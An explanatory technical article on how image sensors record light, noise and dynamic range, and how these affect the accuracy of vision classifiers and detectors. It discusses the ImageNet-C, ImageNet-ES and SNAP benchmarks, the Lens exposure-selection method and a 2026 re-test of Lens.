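# Robustness of Learned Vision Models to Sensor Noise and High Dynamic Range

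## How image sensors record light, and what noise and dynamic range are

A learned vision model is a neural network, a program with millions of adjustable numbers that takes an image and returns a label for it or the positions of the objects in it. Engineers train the network by running it on a large collection of labelled images and adjusting its numbers step by step until its outputs match the labels. Most of these collections come from the web and consist of finished photographs with 8 bits per colour, which allow 256 levels of brightness. Cameras in cars, robots and laboratories can produce images unlike these. A driving camera may face low sun at the mouth of a tunnel, or a pedestrian in dark clothes beside oncoming headlights, and several newer kinds of sensor produce values and noise that no consumer photograph contains. A model is robust to such changes if it still performs well when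 the light, the sensor or the processing differs from what is typical of its training images.

How much a change in the image reduces a vision model's accuracy depends on both the model and the camera, which have separate literatures. Sensor engineers work in electrons and decibels, while machine-learning researchers report accuracy and distribution shift. Noise and the limits on the brightness a sensor can record both originate in the pixel.

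### From photons to numbers

A pixel is a patch of silicon, often only a few thousandths of a millimetre across, that collects electric charge while light falls on it. EMVA (2021), the European trade association for machine vision, models this process in its standard 1288, which manufacturers use to characterise cameras. During the exposure, the silicon absorbs some of the arriving photons, and each absorbed photon frees at most one electron. The fraction of arriving photons that yield an electron is the quantum efficiency. A capacitor then converts the accumulated charge to a voltage, an amplifier raises it, and an analogue-to-digital converter turns it into a whole number. In an ordinary sensor the whole chain is linear, so twice the light gives twice the value, apart from a small offset that is present even in total darkness.

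Takayanagi, Yoshimura and colleagues (2018), in *An Over 90 dB Intra-Scene Single-Exposure Dynamic Range CMOS Image Sensor*, describe a sensor with pixels 3 micrometres wide and a quantum efficiency of about 79% at its green peak. By the EMVA conversion formula, green light of one microwatt per square centimetre delivers roughly 2,500 photons to such a pixel in 10 milliseconds, and a little under 2,000 of them generate electrons.

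A pixel can hold only a limited number of electrons, called its full-well capacity. This is about 40,000 electrons in the linear range of the sensor that Takayanagi and colleagues built, and smaller pixels tend to hold fewer. Once the well is full, the pixel saturates and does not record any further light. EMVA distinguishes full-well capacity from saturation capacity because the converter usually reaches its maximum value before the well fills. For example, a 12-bit converter has a maximum value of 4,095, so if the amplifier gain is one digital level per electron, the image clips at roughly 4,000 electrons even if the well can hold 10,000.

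### What noise consists of

Photons arrive at random times even from a steady lamp, so the number of electrons a pixel collects varies between exposures. This number follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. A pixel that collects 10,000 electrons on average will therefore vary by about 100, and one that collects 100 will vary by about 10. This variation, called shot noise, comes from the light itself, so better electronics cannot remove it. The signal-to-noise ratio, which is the signal divided by the standard deviation of the noise, is 100 in the first case and 10 in the second.

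The electronics add read noise every time they read a pixel, whatever the amount of light. *Exposure-Referred Signal-to-Noise Ratio for Digital Image Sensors* (Gnanasambandam and Chan, 2021) gives read noise of 2 to some tens of electrons for conventional sensors and about 0.2 electrons for sensors that can register single photons. Rounding to whole digital levels adds a small error, with a variance of one twelfth of a squared level. Heat also frees electrons in the silicon, producing dark current. The number of these electrons grows with exposure time and usually with temperature, and they add their own shot noise, which the EMVA model counts with the read noise.

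Unlike these sources, which fluctuate from frame to frame, fixed-pattern noise stays the same. It comes from manufacturing differences between pixels. In a linear sensor, pixels can differ in two ways: the value they give in the dark, called dark signal non-uniformity (DSNU), and how steeply that value rises with light, called photo response non-uniformity (PRNU). EMVA prefers not to call either one "noise" because neither varies over time, but the older term "fixed-pattern noise" is still common.

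With every quantity in electrons, the variance of the pixel values across an evenly lit sensor is then

variance = (S + R² + Q²) / N + D² + (P × S)²

where S is the mean signal, R the read noise, Q the rounding noise, D the DSNU, P the PRNU as a fraction, and N the number of frames that the camera averages. The S inside the bracket is the shot noise. Averaging divides the bracket by N and leaves the last two terms as they were, because the same pattern sits in every frame.

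Suppose each pixel in an array collects about 10,000 electrons, with a read noise of 2 electrons and a photo-response non-uniformity (PRNU) of 0.5%, the upper bound that Takayanagi and colleagues give for their sensor. The fixed pattern then has a standard deviation of 50 electrons, and a single frame has a signal-to-noise ratio of about 89. Averaging 100 frames raises the ratio to about 196, but averaging more frames cannot raise it above 200.

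In dark parts of an image, dark signal non-uniformity (DSNU), the fixed variation between pixels, can be much larger than read noise. In *Dynamic Range Beyond Bit Depth of a CMOS Image Sensor*, Ghosh, Martin and colleagues (2026) combined 100 dark frames from a commercial sensor in its low-gain setting. Combining the frames reduced read noise from about 10 electrons to roughly one, but the spread between pixels was still about 52 electrons. They corrected for this pattern by subtracting the combined dark frame from their later images. A change in temperature or exposure time changes the dark signal, so the stored frame no longer matches it.

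To tell the two sorts of noise apart, engineers take two images of an evenly lit surface at the same exposure and subtract one from the other. The fixed pattern cancels, leaving the frame-to-frame noise. EMVA splits the fixed part further into rows, columns and single pixels, because people notice stripes immediately and stripes disturb many image-processing operations. A vision network builds its first features from small local patterns such as edges, so there is reason to expect stripes to disrupt it more than the same amount of random grain.

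### Dynamic range and decibels

Dynamic range is the ratio between the brightest and the darkest signal that a sensor can record in one image. Engineers often estimate it as the full well divided by the read noise. For example, a full well of 10,000 electrons and a read noise of 2 electrons give a dynamic range of 5,000 to 1. For sensors, the value in decibels is 20 times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio, so 5,000 to 1 is about 74 dB. A factor of ten is 20 dB, and a doubling, which photographers call a stop, is about 6 dB.

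Dynamic range depends on the signal level chosen as the floor. EMVA uses the exposure where the signal-to-noise ratio equals 1. Shot noise counts there too, so the floor in this example is about 2.6 electrons rather than 2, and the dynamic range is 72 dB. Under either definition, the image may not be usable at the dark end, where signal and noise are equal. Requiring a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 raises the floor to about 104 electrons and reduces the range to 40 dB. Imatest, a company that sells camera test charts and software, reports a drop for a consumer camera, the Panasonic G3, from 52 dB at a ratio of 1 to about 31 dB at a ratio of 10.

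As a pixel saturates, its value stops varying, so the measured noise falls to zero. A naive signal-to-noise ratio then climbs towards infinity, even though the pixel no longer carries information about the light. Gnanasambandam and Chan therefore favour a version of the ratio that accounts for how much the output still changes when the light changes, which falls towards zero at saturation.

A linear 24-bit file that stores whole numbers can encode a range of at most about 16.8 million to 1, or 144 dB, but the camera may have recorded less. Data from the 74 dB sensor would fit into 13 bits, and storing them in 24 would add only zeros or finely digitised noise.

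A conventional sensor's dynamic range in a single exposure is usually limited to 65 to 75 dB, according to *Advancements in Active-Pixel-Type CMOS Image Sensor Design Techniques and Architectures* (Sim and Jun, 2026). Imatest calls a scene high dynamic range when the ratio between its brightest and darkest parts exceeds 10,000 to 1, or 80 dB. Its examples include the exit of a tunnel or parking garage and headlights at night, so ordinary driving produces scenes whose full brightness range a conventional sensor cannot capture in one exposure.

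### How sensors gain range

The oldest remedy is to take several exposures and merge them. A long exposure records the shadows and a short one records the highlights. Software uses the long exposure for each pixel unless it has saturated there, in which case it uses the short exposure's value multiplied by the ratio of the exposure times. The range grows by that same ratio, so exposures that differ by a factor of 16 add 24 dB and would take the 74 dB sensor to 98 dB. Because the exposures are taken at different moments, a moving object appears in a different place in each. *Deep Learning for HDR Imaging* (Wang and Yoon, 2021), a survey of merging methods, treats alignment as the crucial and difficult step, with visible artefacts where it fails. Traffic lights and car lamps that use light-emitting diodes are also difficult to record because they flicker several hundred times a second. A short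 exposure can fall entirely within a dark phase, so that a lit signal appears to be off.

Other designs capture the whole range in one exposure. Split pixels pair a large photodiode with a small one, which collects less light in the same time and so is still below saturation when the large one is full. Sim and Jun cite a sensor of this type that reaches 121 dB with a sensitivity ratio of 10 and a second technique, dual conversion gain. In this technique, the circuit reads the same charge twice, once with high amplification for the shadows and once with low amplification for the highlights. Dual conversion gain alone gives about 90 dB. Other sensors add an overflow capacitor to each pixel to store the excess charge from a full photodiode. In one design that Sim and Jun describe, a capacitor of 12.6 femtofarads adds 22 dB and one of 175 femtofarads adds 44 dB, but the capacitors take up space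 on the chip.

Ghosh and colleagues changed the order in which the sensor was read without changing the pixel design. They read the rows containing a bright source many times, before the pixels there could saturate, and the remaining rows once. In the laboratory, this increased the dynamic range of the sensor, which had a 12-bit converter, from about 71 dB to 134 dB. Logarithmic pixels produce a voltage that follows the logarithm of the light intensity. This fits about 120 dB into a small voltage swing but makes differences between the pixels themselves more noticeable.

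Most of these methods combine two or more linear recordings, which creates a drawback where they join that the decibel figure does not reflect. For example, the sensor with a full well of 10,000 electrons could combine two exposures in a ratio of 16.

| Brightness of the spot | Recording in use | Electrons | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just below saturation of the long exposure | Long | 10,000 | about 100 |
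| Just above it | Short | 625 | about 25 |
| Just below saturation of the short exposure | Short | 10,000 | about 100 |

At the join between the long and short exposures in a merged image, the light hardly changes, but the number of electrons behind the pixel value drops by a factor of 16. When shot noise dominates, the signal-to-noise ratio drops by the square root of that, a factor of 4 or 12 dB. The short exposure's 625 electrons become 10,000 units after multiplication, and their noise of 25 becomes 400. A smoothly lit wall would look clean up to a certain brightness and then turn grainy at a line. Takayanagi and colleagues give a drop of about 15 dB for a ratio of 32, which agrees with the square-root rule. Their own sensor reads the same charge at two gains and so discards no electrons, but extra noise from the switch of amplifier still lowered its signal-to-noise ratio by 8 dB at the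 join.

Designers can limit the drop in signal-to-noise ratio by using more steps with smaller ratios between them. Sim and Jun report that dual-gain and overflow sensors require a signal-to-noise ratio of at least 32 dB, or about 40, at the join. The same threshold would limit the ratio between the two exposures above to about 6. A sensor's quoted dynamic range is therefore a poor guide to how noisy a mid-bright object will be. Two sensors with the same dynamic range can differ by several decibels in signal-to-noise ratio at the brightness of a pale car in the sun.

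### From raw image to finished picture

The sensor outputs a raw image, which has one number per pixel, roughly proportional to the light that pixel received. An image signal processor (ISP) turns it into a picture. Two papers on recognising objects in raw images, *FreqAdapt* (2026) and *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* (2025), describe nearly the same sequence of ISP steps. *RAW-Adapter* (2025) adds lens correction to that sequence.

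1. Black-level subtraction removes the offset that remains in total darkness.
2. Defective-pixel correction replaces dead or stuck pixels, usually with a value computed from their neighbours.
3. Lens-shading correction brightens the corners of the image, which receive less light than the centre.
4. Demosaicing fills in colour. Each pixel sits behind a red, green or blue filter and measures one colour only, so this step estimates the other two from the pixels around it.
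5. Denoising smooths random variation while trying to keep edges.
6. White balance scales the three colours so that a grey object looks grey under a yellowish lamp as well as in daylight.
7. Colour correction converts the sensor's own colour response into a standard one.
8. Tone mapping compresses a wide range of brightness into the few levels of an ordinary image.
9. Gamma encoding raises each value to a power of about 1/2.2, which gives dark tones a larger share of the available levels.

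The order of these steps varies. *AdaptiveISP* (2024), for example, places denoising after the conversion to colour, next to a sharpening step. Many cameras finish by compressing the result as a JPEG, which has 8 bits per colour channel.

Gamma encoding matters a good deal at 8 bits. In a linear 8-bit image, a surface at 1% of full brightness gets the value 3, and the next value down, 2, represents a third less light. With gamma encoding, the same surface gets a value of about 31, and the next value down represents about 7% less light.

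Tone mapping can be global, applying one curve to the whole image, or local, adjusting each region according to its surroundings so that details stay visible both in a dark doorway and in the street outside it. With local tone mapping, as Imatest points out, pixel values no longer correspond consistently to scene brightness, so a patch that is darker in the scene may come out lighter in the picture.

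Image processing changes the noise recorded by the sensor. In the raw image, the random noise at one pixel is independent of the noise at the next. Demosaicing and denoising both mix neighbouring pixels, and EMVA lists them, along with sharpening, as operations after which its noise model no longer applies. Gamma encoding then amplifies the remaining noise in the shadows. The noise in a finished photograph is blotchy and depends on the software. Adding independent random noise to photographs imitates it poorly, and doesn't imitate raw noise very well either.

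### Auto-exposure

Before recording an image, the camera needs an exposure time and a gain, which a control loop usually sets. The loop measures the brightness of the latest frame, compares it with a target, and adjusts the exposure time, gain or, in some cameras, aperture for the next frame. The target is commonly a mid-range average brightness. *SEE* (2025), a paper on correcting brightness, treats an image as well exposed when the mean of the finished image is between 0.4 and 0.7 of full scale.

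Longer exposures and higher gain both make the picture brighter, but only longer exposures collect more photons. Gain amplifies shot noise along with the signal. Long exposures blur the image in a moving car, so at night the auto-exposure loop has to rely on gain, and the images are noisier.

Auto-exposure based on mean brightness can also expose important parts of a scene badly. On a scale where saturation is 1, headlights that fill 2% of a night image can add at most 0.02 to its mean, so the loop keeps raising the exposure to brighten the dark road, and the lamps and everything close to them in brightness clip. Imatest warns that automatic cameras often badly overexpose test charts on black backgrounds for the same reason. A bright sky raises the mean, so the loop lowers the exposure and the signal from a shaded pedestrian falls towards the read noise. The loop also sets the exposure from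 earlier frames, so the first frames after a tunnel exit still have the exposure that suited the tunnel.

### Saturation and veiling glare

When people say that the sun "blinded" a camera, they may mean saturation, in which a pixel receives more light than it can record, or veiling glare, in which light reaches the wrong pixels. *Comprehensive stray light (flare) testing* (2023) defines stray light as light that reaches the sensor by any route other than the designed optical path. It may form ghost images or spread as a veil that lowers contrast over part of the picture. Light scatters at lens surfaces, inside the camera body and, in a car, in the windscreen. *External Stray Light Analysis for Automotive Windshields*, an engineering guide by Ehteshami from a maker of optical software, traces light from the sun, sky, streetlamps and headlights through the windscreen to the sensor.

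A veil of scattered light can hide an object without saturating any pixels. If an object is 20% brighter than the road behind it, the road might have a brightness of 1 and the object 1.2. When scattered light adds 10 to each, they become 11 and 11.2, and the contrast falls from 20% to 1.8%.

Software can subtract an even veil and restore the 20% contrast, but the noise the veil added remains. If the road gives 100 electrons and the object 120, shot noise on the road without the veil is 10 electrons, and the difference of 20 is twice the noise. The veil adds 1,000 electrons to each, which raises the noise to about 33, so the same difference is only 0.6 times the noise. These values are far below a full well of 10,000 electrons, so a sensor with a deeper well would do no better.

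Plutino, Bagnati and Rizzi (2024), in *Camera Dynamic Range Measurement*, measured how much the lens reduces dynamic range. They lit a chart of grey patches from behind and stacked up to five printed transparencies to make the dark patches darker. They then photographed the chart through four lenses, merging exposures where necessary so that neither saturation nor noise would limit the measured range. With five layers, the white patch was about 10,500 times as bright as the darkest patch. In the raw data from one 24 mm lens, the ratio was about 4,100. Across all their tests, the loss averaged 48%, and it increased with the contrast of the scene.

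Imatest reaches a similar view by counting reflections. A well-coated glass surface still reflects about 0.5% of the light, and light that bounces twice can return to the sensor. A lens with five separate components allows 45 such double bounces. Imatest puts the dynamic range of practical cameras at around 70 to 90 dB, even when the sensor's data sheet lists 120 or 150 dB, and in 2017 it had heard of no camera much above 100 dB. Imatest has a commercial interest because it sells charts, and the 2017 remark is old, but Plutino and colleagues support the same view. So do Ghosh and colleagues, who obtained their 134 dB with a laser on an optical bench and name read noise and scattering in the camera optics as the two remaining limits. The automotive image quality standard from IEEE (2025), the professional body for electrical engineers, accordingly treats flare and dynamic range as separate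 camera attributes.

Lens flare and saturation often occur together. In a simulated night scene in *ISETHDR* (2024), a study of sensors for driving, flare saturates large areas of the image from the large photodiodes of a split-pixel sensor. The small photodiodes still record contrast there, so a motorcyclist is easier to see in the combined image. The extra range reduces saturation but does not remove the flare. Saturation also makes glare harder to remove, because the calculation requires the true brightness of the lamp that caused it, and the lamp is usually the first thing to clip. *How to deal with glare for improved perception of Autonomous Vehicles* (Alam, Kaleem and Kelouwani, 2024) therefore estimates the brightness of the saturated regions before computing and removing the scattered light.

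### What a network learns from photographs

Two types of network recur in this field. A classifier assigns one label to a whole image, and the usual score is accuracy, the share of test images it labels correctly. A detector finds objects within an image and returns a box, a class and a confidence value for each. (Sensor engineers sometimes call the sensor itself a detector; here the word always means the network.)

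A detector's box counts as correct if its class is right and it overlaps the true box enough. Enough overlap often means that the area the two boxes share is at least half of the total area they cover. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds. Accepting boxes with lower confidence raises recall and usually lowers precision, so the evaluation runs through all confidence levels and averages precision over recall. This gives the average precision for one class, and the mean over all classes is the mean average precision, or mAP. Some benchmarks also average over several overlap thresholds, which gives lower scores, and mAP values from different benchmarks are not comparable.

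Training fits a network to its training images. If the images it processes in use differ systematically from those, which researchers call distribution shift, its scores generally fall, even when a person finds the new images easy. Engineers often address this by fine-tuning the network, which means continuing its training on a smaller set of images of the new kind.

Networks trained on web photographs mostly see images that an image signal processor (ISP) has already altered. *Toward Efficient Deep Blind RAW Image Restoration* (2024) notes that phones and digital cameras contain such a processor to make sensor readings pleasant to the human eye. Nearly every photograph on the web has gone through one. These photographs have neutral greys, lifted shadows, mostly suppressed noise and, because of auto-exposure, moderate mean brightness. People also tend not to upload failed pictures. Nothing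 in training penalises a network for relying on these regularities or indicates that they come from the camera rather than the world. Alam and colleagues gamma-encoded all the reference images in their tests to match the data on which vision networks usually train.

A mid-grey surface at 18% of full brightness has a value of about 117 out of 255 in a gamma-encoded photograph, but 46 in a linear raw image. In a linear 24-bit image whose scale extends to the brightness of headlights, a pedestrian might have a value of nearly 1,700, one ten-thousandth of the maximum. That leaves ample room for detail, but simply dividing the image down to 8 bits would reduce the pedestrian's pixel values to zero. The raw file still contains the information, and a better conversion or fine-tuning could make use of it. Where the pixels saturated, or where veiling glare left the difference in brightness below the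 noise, a single frame contains little or nothing for further training to recover.

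## ImageNet-ES: standard classifiers tested through a real camera

Most robustness tests leave out the camera. Researchers add noise or blur to finished photographs in software and count how many more mistakes a network makes. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2018) introduced the best-known test of this kind, ImageNet-C. It is based on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes that most image classifiers are trained or tested on. ImageNet-C applies 15 corruptions to the test photographs, including Gaussian noise, shot noise, motion blur, fog and JPEG compression, each at five strengths. Networks may not be trained on these corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to measure how well they handle corruptions that were not in their training data.

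The score for each corruption compares a network with AlexNet, a network from 2012:

corruption error = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅)

Here E₁ to E₅ are the network's error rates at the five strengths and A₁ to A₅ are AlexNet's. ResNet-50, a convolutional network, averaged 76.7% over the 15 corruptions. Its error rate on clean photographs was 23.9%, against AlexNet's 43.5%. After Hendrycks and Dietterich subtracted each network's clean error, the two networks lost almost the same accuracy to corruption. They also tried removing noise before classification, but the average rose to 82.1%, probably because the denoiser slightly blurred images that had no noise.

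### What software cannot add to a finished photograph

Gaussian noise of equal strength everywhere models camera noise poorly. Kamann and Rother's *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models* (2020) criticised ImageNet-C's corruptions as unrealistic and added a new noise model. This model applies separate brightness and colour noise to linear pixel values and makes dark pixels noisier than bright ones, as they tend to be in a gamma-encoded photograph.

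Kamann and Rother tested networks that assign a class to every pixel of a street scene. For each class, they divided the area where prediction and truth agree by the total area that either covers, then averaged the results over the classes. One of the stronger networks, with an Xception-71 backbone, scored 78.6% on clean images, 14.9% with Gaussian noise, 19.4% with ImageNet-C's shot noise, and 50.2% with the new, more realistic noise model. These figures show that a robustness score depends strongly on the noise formula, but they do not prove that realistic noise is milder, because each noise type has its own scale of strengths.

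Even a perfect formula would start from an already exposed and processed photograph. Darkening it a hundredfold in software leaves the signal-to-noise ratio almost unchanged, apart from rounding, whereas a real exposure a hundred times shorter would cut the ratio at least tenfold. Added noise could roughly imitate this loss, but software cannot recover detail lost to saturation. If two surfaces are one and a half times and three times too bright for the pixel, both have the value 255 in the file, and no later darkening can separate them, though a shorter exposure would have recorded the difference. A test on finished files therefore cannot show what a different camera setting would have gained.

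### Photographing a screen

In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) tested classifiers on photographs retaken with a real camera. They displayed 2,000 ImageNet photographs from 200 classes on a large screen in a dark room and photographed each one many times, with two ceiling lamps on and off. The resulting 202,000 captures form ImageNet-ES (ES stands for environment and sensor).

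For each of the 1,000 test photographs and each lighting condition, the camera took five shots with auto-exposure and 27 with manual settings. The manual settings combined three values each of ISO (the camera's gain setting), from 250 to 16,000; exposure time, from 1/1000 to 1/4 of a second; and aperture (the width of the lens opening), from f/16 to f/5. The brightest combination makes the image about 160,000 times brighter than the darkest, a difference of 17 stops, so some of the manual shots are bound to be nearly black or nearly white.

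The table shows accuracy in per cent for some of the eleven models. The last column shows accuracy with the manual setting that performed best on the test images.

| Model | Parameters | Original photographs | Auto-exposure | Average of 27 settings | Best setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 26 million | 86.3 | 32.2 | 50.2 | 80.1 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 5 million | 88.1 | 51.4 | 58.1 | 83.8 |
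| SwinV2-B | 88 million | 92.0 | 60.1 | 65.6 | 89.0 |
| OpenCLIP-h | 632 million | 94.7 | 79.1 | 77.6 | 94.7 |
| DINOv2-g | 1.1 billion | 94.7 | 84.3 | 79.6 | 94.2 |

Every model lost accuracy with auto-exposure, from 10 points for DINOv2-g to 54 for ResNet-50. The two models in this table that lost the least are large and were trained on far more images than ImageNet contains. Choice of exposure mattered about as much as choice of model. At its best setting, EfficientNet-B0 was more accurate than OpenCLIP-h with auto-exposure, although OpenCLIP-h has about 120 times as many parameters. However, Baek and colleagues found that setting by looking at the test results, so the last column is an upper limit that a camera could not reach unaided.

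For eight of the eleven models, auto-exposure did worse than the average of 27 settings, even though some of those settings are nearly useless. Baek and colleagues conclude that auto-exposure suits human taste rather than neural networks. The camera may instead have overexposed this particular scene, a bright screen in a dark room. The scene resembles test charts on black backgrounds, which cameras often overexpose, according to Imatest. Accuracy was at least steady with auto-exposure. Switching the lamps changed it by 2.4 to 4.4 points in the models compared, but by up to 18.2 points with a single manual setting.

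The 2024 paper gives mixed evidence on whether training against digital corruptions helps on ImageNet-ES. In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix, two methods that distort training images heavily. Accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 51.0% to 57.4%, but accuracy on ImageNet-ES fell slightly, from 49.6% to 49.1%. Replacing half the training images with real captures raised the ImageNet-ES score to 55.8%. In the comparison of ready-made models, a ResNet-50 trained with the same two methods scored 53.3% with auto-exposure, against 32.2% for the plain version. However, the paper lists that model as pretrained on a much larger image collection, so the distortions may not explain its higher score. The fine-tuning experiment is a cleaner comparison, though it used only about 1,000 original photographs.

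Real captures are slow to collect, so Kim, Baek and Kim (2026), in *ImageNet-sES*, trained a network to make clean photographs look as if they were taken with a given camera setting, using as few as 200 real images per setting. Adding the translated images to the training data improved accuracy on both ImageNet-ES and ImageNet-C.

Digital corruptions can also help predict which photographs a classifier will get wrong after a real recapture. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 44 classifiers in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*. For each classifier, they averaged the probability it gave to the correct class over 18 corrupted versions of a photograph, and ranked the photographs by that average. Under mild conditions, the riskiest fifth contained 67% of the failures on captures from a screen and 45% on captures from prints. Ranking by the classifier's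 confidence on the clean photograph instead gave 58% and 36%, and a random fifth would contain about 20%. Under the most extreme print conditions, the corruption-based ranking was barely better than chance.

### Lens: letting the classifier's confidence choose the exposure

If a good exposure recovers most of the lost accuracy, a camera needs a way to find it without knowing the right answer. Baek, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, proposed a method called Lens:

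1. The camera photographs the same scene at each candidate setting, of which there were 27 in the main tests.
2. The classifier processes every photograph and converts its scores into probabilities that add up to 1.
3. Lens takes the largest probability for each photograph as the classifier's confidence.
4. It keeps the photograph with the highest confidence, and the classifier's label for that photograph is the answer.

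Lens needs no labels and leaves the model unchanged, unlike exposure control trained jointly with a detector. It can also choose a different setting for each model and scene. But it works only if the model's more confident answers are more likely to be correct. Suppose a model labels a toy dog "dog" with a probability of 0.55 in one photograph and 0.80 in another, but "frog" with 0.90 in a third, badly overexposed one. Lens would keep the third photograph and answer "frog". Baek and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, especially for models whose confidence is poorly calibrated.

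For the test, they built a second benchmark, ImageNet-ES-Diverse. A screen emits its own light, so room lighting affects it less than it would an ordinary object. They therefore printed the 1,000 test photographs on A4 plastic banners and photographed them under six lighting conditions, with the same 27 manual settings and five auto-exposure shots. This gave 192,000 captures.

Averaged over 12 model configurations, Lens raised accuracy from 59.8% with auto-exposure to 85.6% on the screen captures, and from 34.2% to 59.8% on the prints. Taking all 27 photographs took 2.41 seconds per scene. Using only the 18 quickest settings cut this to 0.16 seconds. With EfficientNet-B0, this did not lower accuracy on the screen captures, but on the prints, which need more light, accuracy fell from 39.6% to 31.4%, compared with 19.9% for auto-exposure.

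On the prints, choosing settings scene by scene had little advantage over the best fixed setting. The researchers identified that setting in hindsight, as the manual one that worked best on average across all models and both benchmarks. It reached 58.3% on the prints, only 1.5 points below Lens, and 73.4% on the screen captures, well short of Lens. A fixed setting could thus achieve nearly all of the gain over auto-exposure on the prints, which raises the question of why auto-exposure did so badly.

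### The 2026 re-test

Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues repeated the printed experiment with a different camera in *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks* (November 2026). They chose 20 of the 1,000 photographs at random, printed them on vinyl and lit them with a studio lamp at five intensities. For each print and intensity, they took three shots with auto-exposure and 27 with the same manual settings as before.

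The published description of ImageNet-ES-Diverse does not fully specify how large the photographs were on the page, so Yuan and colleagues tried four set-ups. In set-up (a), each image pixel was printed as one dot at 600 dots per inch, which made a typical photograph about 2 centimetres wide. The lens was at 28 millimetres, and the letter-size page nearly filled the height of the frame. Set-up (b) used the same prints with the lens zoomed in to 70 millimetres. Set-up (c) used photographs about 13 centimetres wide at 28 millimetres, and set-up (d) used these larger prints with zoom. After cropping, a typical photograph measured about 310 by 235 pixels in set-up (a) and 5,185 by 3,855 in set-up (d). Set-up (a) is the closest match to the released benchmark, where a typical photograph measures 278 by 208 pixels.

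The researchers ran 12 model configurations on all four sets of captures and on the released captures of the same 20 photographs. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Captures | Auto-exposure | Lens | Best fixed setting, in hindsight | Best setting per image, in hindsight | Average of 27 settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released ImageNet-ES-Diverse | 28.4 | 49.0 | 51.5 | 74.6 | 19.8 |
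| (a) Small print | 53.9 | 52.3 | 55.2 | 79.2 | 31.2 |
| (b) Small print, zoomed | 60.9 | 59.5 | 60.5 | 81.3 | 37.4 |
| (c) Large print | 86.3 | 85.1 | 86.7 | 94.7 | 56.4 |
| (d) Large print, zoomed | 87.6 | 87.0 | 87.3 | 95.8 | 58.9 |

On the released captures, Lens beat auto-exposure by about 21 points and was ahead for all 12 models. In the four new set-ups, auto-exposure was ahead on average, by 0.6 to 1.6 points depending on the set-up, but Lens still did better for four or five of the 12 models in each. EfficientNet-B0 did better with Lens in all four set-ups, and ResNet-50 in three.

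Lens scored about the same on the released captures and set-up (a), 49.0% and 52.3%, and so did the best fixed setting. Auto-exposure's score nearly doubled, from 28.4% on the released captures to 53.9% on set-up (a). The large advantage reported for Lens on prints therefore seems to come more from unusually poor auto-exposure in the original captures than from the selection method.

Why auto-exposure failed there is still unclear. Yuan and colleagues found the released auto-exposure images noticeably darker and blurrier than their own, and they suggest four possible causes: the quality of the printing and recapture, the area over which the camera measured brightness, the lighting, and the camera itself. For example, if a small photograph sits on a white page, the camera may set the exposure for the page and leave the photograph dark. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because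 auto-exposure did well in set-up (a), which also had a small photograph on a white page. However, the two cameras may measure brightness differently. Finding the cause would require the original uncropped captures and their exposure data.

The re-test's sample is small. Each model was tested on 20 photographs under five lighting conditions, but the five captures of one photograph are not independent tests. With 20 independent cases and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 11 points. Comparing two methods on the same photographs reduces the error, but differences of one or two points still mean little. The re-test therefore does not establish that auto-exposure is better than Lens. It gives much stronger evidence that the 21-point advantage depends on how the captures were made, because the same models showed that advantage on the released data for the same 20 photographs.

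Better exposure choice could still help a great deal, judging by the column for the best setting per image, where accuracy ranges from 79% to 96% in the new set-ups. A controller that doesn't know the correct label could not match those figures, because a photograph counts as correct if the model is right at any one of 27 settings, which gives a guessing model 27 chances.

Yuan and colleagues also tested real objects, using scale models of a dog, a frog and two cars. They photographed each one under three lighting conditions (weak reflected light, light from the front and light from behind) with 288 manual settings. Average accuracy was 62.5% with auto-exposure and 51.4% with Lens. Auto-exposure did better for eight classifiers and Lens for two, with two tied. But there were only 12 combinations of object and lighting, so each one changes a classifier's accuracy by more than 8 points, and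 the 11-point gap is little more than one combination. Choosing the best setting for each image gave 97.9%, partly because there were 288 chances to be right. A larger choice of settings may also hurt Lens, because it gives the classifier more chances to be confidently wrong.

The Lens authors do not appear to have replied to the re-test as of early December 2026, but their laboratory had already criticised part of the method. In *Measurement Plasticity*, Im, Lee and colleagues (2025) wrote that selecting captures by confidence alone is prone to overconfident mistakes. Their replacement compares the network's internal responses to each capture with its typical responses to ordinary ImageNet photographs and keeps the captures that match best. It then makes several digitally altered copies of each, discards the copies on which the model is least certain, and takes a majority vote among the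 predictions for the rest. With CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, this reached 87.9% on ImageNet-ES and 67.3% on ImageNet-ES-Diverse, compared with 82.5% and 61.1% for Lens. Because Im and colleagues used the same two benchmarks, their reported gains over auto-exposure are open to the same doubt. They recommend the method for static scenes, such as those in inspection, because the camera must take several photographs.

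### SNAP: real objects at hundreds of settings

In *SNAP*, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2025) ran a larger test with real objects. They first examined the camera settings recorded in 13 common image collections. Only about 45 million of the 980 million images they could download had complete records. Between 50 and 80% of the images were taken with automatic settings, and most showed well-lit places.

The researchers then arranged 100 scenes on a table covered in grey cloth, each with two to five objects of one kind, such as cups, keyboards or backpacks. They photographed every scene at 1,000 lux, roughly an overcast day, and at 10 lux, roughly twilight. The camera stepped through exposure time, ISO and aperture one stop at a time. The researchers discarded images that were almost entirely black or white and grouped the remaining 37,558 by how many stops brighter or darker each was than the exposure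 closest to the camera's automatic choice.

Only two of the 23 classifiers matched their ImageNet accuracy on the whole set, and the others fell by 10 to 50%. Accuracy peaked within two stops of the automatic exposure, where eight of the ten best models matched or exceeded their ImageNet scores. This agrees better with the re-test than with the 2024 claim that auto-exposure suits people and not networks. Underexposure hurt the classifiers more than overexposure did, while the opposite was true for the 16 object detectors. Scale helped here as well. One very large classifier, trained on about two billion images, kept its accuracy above 70% even on photographs that were nearly all black or nearly all white.

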